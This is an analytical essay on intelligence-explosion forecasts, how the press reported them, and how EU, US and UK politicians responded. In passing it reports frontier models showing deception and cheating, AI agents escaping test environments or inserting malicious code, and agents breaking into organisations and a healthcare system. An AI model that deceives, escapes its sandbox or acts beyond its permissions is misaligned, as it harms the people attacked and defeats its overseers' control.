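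The paper's most quoted figure is that a year's worth of progress could eventually take five weeks. It comes from a simple model in which AI has taken over all AI research and the growth rate *g* depends on the quality of the software, *A*:

g = c × A^(λ − β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the *r* that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Historical data give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then takes only 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

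4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is a little over ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

The result is very sensitive to *r*, which is about 1.4 in this calculation. If *r* were 1.1, the same tenfold speed-up would take about five years. The paper gives 90% ranges for *r* in three subfields of AI research, and two of the three extend below 1.

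They also explain why the estimates of *r* may be wrong. The data come from years in which companies rapidly added computing power, so some of the progress credited to better software may be due to hardware, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make *r* too low. At a more basic level, nobody has direct evidence of how much slow steps, such as training runs that can last three months or more, would hold research back, and nobody knows which tasks will stay hard to automate.

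Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. They argue that the stakes are high enough that governments should prepare now.

### How the press summarised it

Journalists reported most of the numbers correctly but often weakened or dropped the conditions. In *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, Bradley Olson (2026) wrote for Axios that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, though the researchers had argued only that such models could. Olson did report that the researchers considered an explosion far from certain, but only further down in the article.

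Stan (2026) was more careful in *The window for action may close*, her article for The Next Web. She kept the words "tentative extrapolations" and explained that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so readers would not mistake the paper for the position of OpenAI or Anthropic. She also noted that Dawn Song, whom the paper lists only under the University of California, Berkeley, is Meta's vice president of AI research, according to The Wall Street Journal.

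In South Korea, 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the researchers think AI could automate most complex, months-long research projects within two years. The researchers gave a similar date, but they attributed it to some tentative extrapolations, not to themselves, and did not write "most". The headline led with the threat to humanity, which is the extreme end of the range of possible outcomes in the paper.

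The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn put the five-week figure in its headline. In the article, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董 wrote that the figure assumes full automation and steady returns to research. Without those assumptions, the headline reads like a near-term forecast. The calculation has no start date, because the 17 months begin only when AI has taken over all the research.

HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's report, presented the paper as a warning from the "godfathers" of AI. It also said that Yann LeCun, the third researcher often given that title, took no part. His absence makes it less accurate to cite the paper as the view of the field's founders.

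Some researchers, like journalists, have simplified. In a summary for policymakers, Chan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had reported systems "routinely" completing research tasks that would take staff days. But according to OpenAI's own figures for October, its agents had a 35% success rate on tasks of only four to eight hours.

### An official assessment and an open statement

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chairs and the British government published in February, involved a wider range of people. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the day of the launch, summarises its message as accelerating capabilities, growing risks and safeguards that are failing to keep up. Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation. Chan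 and colleagues cite the report to support the claim that people cannot yet rely on AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

Its many authors include Hinton and three people who do not expect AI to transform society overnight: Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A paper by a group with such different views is better evidence of common ground than one whose authors chose to work with one another. But a text that they can all accept is unlikely to commit them to a date or a probability. The paper also appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

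An open statement can attract far more names because signing requires less. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published one that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

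As with the insiders' July letter, a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory expects. Even someone who thinks superintelligence will never come could sign, since they would lose nothing by banning something impossible. Opponents of regulation often cite a lack of scientific consensus as a reason to wait for more evidence before restricting AI, whereas under this proposal it would keep the ban in force.

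### Whether experts agree

Experts agree on some claims about AI but not others, so one writer can honestly report that they agree and another that there is no consensus. Many researchers accept that an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, but far fewer would accept that one will begin by 2028. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026) found that researchers were divided on the risks, the timing and even the possibility of such an explosion, and that many rejected the idea altogether.

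The method of gathering opinions also matters. A joint paper shows agreement by design, since people who disagree don't sign it. The paper by 22 authors shows that serious researchers, inside and outside the companies, hold a view, but not how many others do. The about 114 people in the AAAI survey who did not dismiss scaling outnumber the paper's authors five to one, yet they were a minority of respondents.

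Joint texts can also share authors. Six of the 22 researchers who wrote Chan and colleagues' paper helped write the International AI Safety Report, and seven contributed to a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. The paper cites both works to support its claims about loss of control. Three people worked on both, so ten of the 22 were citing their own work. This is normal in a small field, but a columnist who presents the three publications as separate confirmations counts some people two or three times.

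There is also no neutral way to choose the experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them with the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see the group's responses between rounds. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only 4% of those who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company, and fewer than 1% of those who gave a region were in Africa. People who study AI risk know the arguments well, but many presumably chose the subject because it already worried them. In the AAAI survey, by contrast, a respondent might have spent a career on computer vision without studying how a society loses control of a technology. At least five of Chan's 21 co-authors work for AI companies, so they have the usual advantages and conflicts of insiders.

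In 2023, AI researchers as a group considered an outcome as bad as extinction unlikely but possible. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so there is more agreement about its eventual importance than the public argument suggests, though less about whether it will become that important by 2040.

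The sources support the claim that expected timelines have shortened more strongly than they support any particular year. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. In the nine months to May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact in 2040. Hinton wrote in October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to think one could happen soon.

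Forecasts have moved in both directions. In February, the researchers behind *AI 2027* postponed their date for AGI, but by November they had changed their minds again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their latest update, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

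## How policymakers have responded

Politicians who cite forecasts about AI seldom say where the dates come from. In 2025 a campaign group got the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, to explain one of these dates.

### How executives' remarks reached a budget speech

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2025) argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, meaning 2026.

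She used the forecast only as an example. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, and she complained that 90% of the current budget was allocated from the start, with less than 4% available for changing needs. Her conclusion would hold even if the new date was wrong, since a forecast that moves by 24 years within one budget period is a good reason to keep money in reserve. But she gave no source for the new date.

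The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission supplied quotations as well as names.

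On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories from Europe, including Britain, and North America. The signatories called the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage reproduced on the blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). Within a week more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Shrishak and Birhane, who had both signed the letter.

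In that passage the signatories named the three executives but not Bengio, an academic with no AI product to sell. His presence on the list weakens the charge that the Commission relied on marketing alone, but it doesn't justify the date. The 2047 forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey is close to the 2050 estimate that von der Leyen presented as outdated. "Human reasoning" may be a lower standard than performing every possible task, but she didn't say which standard she meant.

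A Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That claim is defensible and was all the argument about the budget needed, but it differs from the one in the speech, which gave a date. Even with 2026 nearly over, nobody can settle whether the original claim was right, because an enthusiast can point to the Riemann proof and a sceptic to how often AI agents still fail at a day's research work. Combs overstated the claim by describing it as a comment about superintelligence, a word von der Leyen never used in the speech.

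The ICCL also noticed that a link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not disclosed its use of AI. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that its staff use AI under human oversight. The link suggests that someone used OpenAI's product while answering a question about whether the Commission relied too much on people like OpenAI's chief executive, though it doesn't show that the sources were wrong.

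It is harder to establish whether the forecast changed any policy. Shrishak and Birhane point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". But the Commission published that plan in April 2025, a month before the speech. They also cite what the Commission spent on its own AI tool, about 7 million euros over three years, and on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, nearly 200 million euros between 2020 and 2024. Most of those contract payments came before the speech, and an office can have good reasons to buy a text generator even if it doesn't reason like a person. The documented link between executives and the speech therefore doesn't extend to the Commission's spending.

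Like von der Leyen, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, repeated such claims. Shrishak and Birhane quote him as saying that machines now surpass people in intelligence. He endorsed Huang in the same speech.

### The same kind of witness, sixteen months later

On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen again cited the heads of AI companies, this time to argue for slowing down. She told the European Parliament they had said it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She didn't name them, but her next phrase, "to pace the frontier", repeats the title of the essay Amodei had published four days earlier. She argued that governments had no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the companies building the systems.

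Anyone who thought in 2025 that she should not rely on executives' claims about AI's progress should be equally wary of their claims about its dangers. Her case was stronger this time because she also cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. Outside investigators had examined the best-known of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face. Her claim that models now in development will allow hacking on an unprecedented scale was still a forecast.

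Her proposals were much milder than the warning. She promised to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing advanced models and detecting threats early, and to hold a meeting with the leading laboratories about how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down.

Europe also has less to lose from a slowdown than the United States, which is home to most of the leading companies. In *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) describe a major shift from 2025, when the Commission called European AI essential to the continent's independence, to 2026, when von der Leyen said that Europe could get the greatest value from AI without developing it. Her statement fits a wider theme of European independence in her *State of the Union 2026 Address*. If executives' interests are a reason to discount their statements, the same applies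 to governments.

Some of the Commission's contacts with companies concern matters the companies know best, such as what their own models can do today. By early May 2026, Anthropic had briefed officials on the hacking abilities of a preview version of its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) covered the Commission's new team of 38 officials on 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The headline makes the team sound like a reaction to events, but the Commission would probably have needed the staff anyway, because its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August, a date set in 2024.

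### Legislators who adopt the warnings

Some members of the US Congress have taken up insiders' warnings almost immediately. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded on 22 November 2026 to the essay Alexandr Wang of Meta had published that day. She asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. She said her priorities were to rein in the laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027.

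Ansari's statement is clearly linked to the essay, but the demand is her own. Wang had asked companies to change course and had not called for a pause or for legislation. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. He wanted democratic government to set the agenda instead of taking its cues from the industry. Fithian favours halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China, so he and Ansari want similar things. But a politician who waits for the next warning from a laboratory before speaking lets the industry choose when the public debates the subject.

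On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He said he was not an expert but listened to people who were, and he cited Geoffrey Hinton, who briefed Congress in September and has said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The table lists Sanders's main sources, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

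| Source | What Sanders took from it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | A 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades | Personal estimate |
| Yoshua Bengio | Nobody knows how to make sure machines won't turn against people | Expert view of current methods |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Evidence from recent years shows AI is unpredictable and hard to control | Company chief's summary of research |
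| Elon Musk | People are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years | Company chief's forecast |
| Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham | More AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined | Government count |
| Australia's prime minister | An OpenAI agent hacked into the country's healthcare system | Government report of an incident |
| Opinion polls | 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities, and 81% think Congress does too little to regulate AI | Public opinion |

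The government reports are the easiest of these to check. They support rules on security and on what companies let their agents do, and neither kind of rule requires believing in superintelligence. The case for the ban depends on the first four rows, where the evidence is weakest. Hinton's number is well below the 50% that Garton Ash attributed to him in August.

Senators can use the polls to judge what voters might accept, but not how dangerous AI is. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre because of its noise or effect on electricity bills. Sanders added that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or suspend data centre construction, but such votes are probably held where opponents have already organised.

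Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes Sanders as saying most scientists believe AI "could" become smarter than people in the very near future. The word "could" makes the claim hard to disprove, since even a scientist who gives it a 5% chance believes it could happen. The median forecasts in the surveys put the most demanding milestones decades away. He also suggested that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". Such services also fail for ordinary reasons, so each failure needs an investigation before it counts as evidence about AI.

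Sanders compared AI companies with a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant whose food makes customers sick. Regulators can test a toy against a known standard, but no comparable test shows that a future AI system will stay under control. The comparison is more useful for deciding who should bear the burden of proof. Sanders wants developers to wait until safety rules exist, and some companies have moved closer to his position. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote two days before Sanders's speech that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each successive level of capability.

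The timing makes the speech look like a reaction to the companies. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* correctly described a delay. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was "halting" development of its most advanced models, which a reader could take to mean a permanent stop.

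But the warnings about extinction gave Sanders stronger arguments for restrictions he already wanted. He had called for a pause in December 2025 for other reasons. Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025) reports that the month before, he had worried that robot soldiers would make war easier to start. When he called for the pause, he quoted predictions by Musk and Bill Gates that people would hardly need to work, and asked how anyone would then earn an income. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* notes that he also accused technology billionaires of enriching themselves while ignoring workers. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* lists his earlier proposals for public ownership of AI and a moratorium on data centres.

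There is some tension in his quoting executives while telling the public not to trust them, but he can reasonably give more weight to what they admit against their interests than to what they promise. Amodei's statement that AI is hard to control is such an admission, but Musk's prediction about jobs is not, because Musk also sells robots.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders plans to reintroduce when the new Congress meets in January. It would create a federal department for AI, suspend advanced development until that department had set safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Violators could face decades in prison and have their companies broken up. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, superintelligence in the bill means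 AI that exceeds a human brain's abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity.

The first half of that definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI, so the ban might take effect much earlier than its name suggests. The second half could include a narrow model that only designs viruses. Because violations could lead to prison, companies would need to know which systems they may build. TechRadar also points out that the bill goes far beyond the industry's proposals, since OpenAI wants to raise its limits as safety methods improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent limit.

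### Officials who reject them

David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, rejected the warnings days after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, posting on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". As evidence, he argued that the leading models had similar scores, whereas in those narratives one model improved itself and left its rivals far behind.

That was a fair reading of the scores, and it counts against a single company suddenly pulling away, but not against all of them progressing faster at once. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This finding concerns the kind of self-improvement that Sacks thought the evidence had refuted, though one doubling is far from the runaway process he described.

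Trump's early objections to state AI rules were economic. Colorado Politics reports that in November 2025 he called for a single federal standard in place of 50 sets of state rules, which he said threatened a "Growth Engine". A president could hold that view and still take AI's risks seriously, because a single federal standard could be strict.

By September 2026 Trump was rejecting the danger itself. On 14 September he called fears about AI a hoax and spoke of a sick conspiracy against him and data centres, according to a column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The same month, Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* reported that he saw no need for other safeguards. These remarks contain no evidence about AI systems. The Okaz columnist called the warnings forecasts rather than proof, but argued that uncertainty doesn't give anyone permission to gamble.

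Soares and Jahangir report that American officials and some executives make a more serious argument, that slowing down could give China the advantage. Anyone who wants the United States to act alone needs to answer this argument, which is why Amodei combined his call for a slower pace with limits on chip exports. But the argument is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, since the race matters only if AI will be extremely powerful. Someone could believe AI will be that powerful and still expect it to be easy to control, but they would need to explain incidents such as the one in July.

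### Narrower duties

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

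Its title, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", is misleading to anyone who knows the technical term, because Trump has adopted "super intelligence" as another name for artificial intelligence in general. Common Dreams noted this usage when it explained that Wang meant something else by the term. The title is therefore not evidence that the White House expects machines far more intelligent than people.

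Amodei had proposed outside evaluators in an essay 17 days earlier, and his company signed the accord, so the essay may have influenced it. But people had been proposing outside audits of AI for years, so the White House may have got the idea elsewhere. The accord also lacks a regulator that can punish a company for ignoring its auditor, the feature that critics of Amodei's proposal thought most important.

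The timing of a British call for AI legislation was more clearly coincidental. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A week earlier, the government had published an update on its AI plans that listed no bill on frontier AI. The committee's statement came six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and two days after Amodei's essay, but parliamentary inquiries usually take months. The committee also based its case on human rights, which AI can violate without being superintelligent. Parliamentary committees normally publish the evidence they receive, so readers can trace their conclusions without requesting documents, whereas tracing von der Leyen's sentence required such a request.

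American states have imposed some legal duties on AI developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A few months later he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. His office cited the report, so the influence of expert opinion on this law is documented. New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

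Both state laws predate the September 2026 warnings, so the warnings can't have caused them. The laws also show that legislators can act without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is near. A duty to report incidents is useful whether AI is about to transform the world or remains an ordinary technology with serious faults.

Insiders have also addressed governments directly. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a series of talks with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes them. China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Governments prepare summits well in advance, so the timing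 does not suggest that the briefing produced the agreement. The executives may still have helped to persuade diplomats in earlier, undisclosed conversations.

### The warnings about encryption

In late November and early December 2026, the public heard a warning about AI and information security that had little to do with extinction. According to a column on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, the Guardian reported that AI companies were sitting on a "bombshell" that could disrupt the security of banks and governments within months. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then said that recent developments in AI posed "a significant threat" to information security. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare and Google's parent, Alphabet, published an open letter urging organisations to change their encryption.

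Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Multiplying the primes 61 and 53 takes seconds, but finding them from their product, 3,233, takes longer. When the primes have hundreds of digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical time, though nobody has proved that a fast method can't exist.

Security experts have long expected quantum computers to break this kind of encryption, so they have developed "post-quantum" methods based on problems they believe are hard even for those machines. The new fear is that AI will find a mathematical shortcut that lets ordinary computers break the older encryption years earlier than expected.

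According to TechCentral.ie, the NSA based its warning on privately disclosed developments, so officials were relying on information that outsiders couldn't examine, as they often do with insiders' forecasts. But the request was much easier to justify. Organisations that handle sensitive data needed to switch to post-quantum encryption anyway, and American standards for it have existed since 2024, so switching sooner is far less disruptive than halting AI research. The switch doesn't guarantee security, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind the new encryption are hard either, and an AI that found a shortcut through the old problems might find one through the new ones.

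The columnist, who is generally sceptical of talk about machine gods, connected these warnings with the British authorities' advice to store bottled water and tinned food and the Financial Conduct Authority's suggestion to keep a second bank account. He concluded that the advice was about AI. It may have been, but he quoted no official who said so, and the wars he mentioned in Europe and the Middle East could explain the advice about food just as well.

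The details of such a discovery should stay secret, since publishing the method would give it to criminals. But if the method recovers large primes, a company could prove that it works without revealing how, by announcing the two prime factors of one of the large numbers that cryptographers have published as challenges. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying them.
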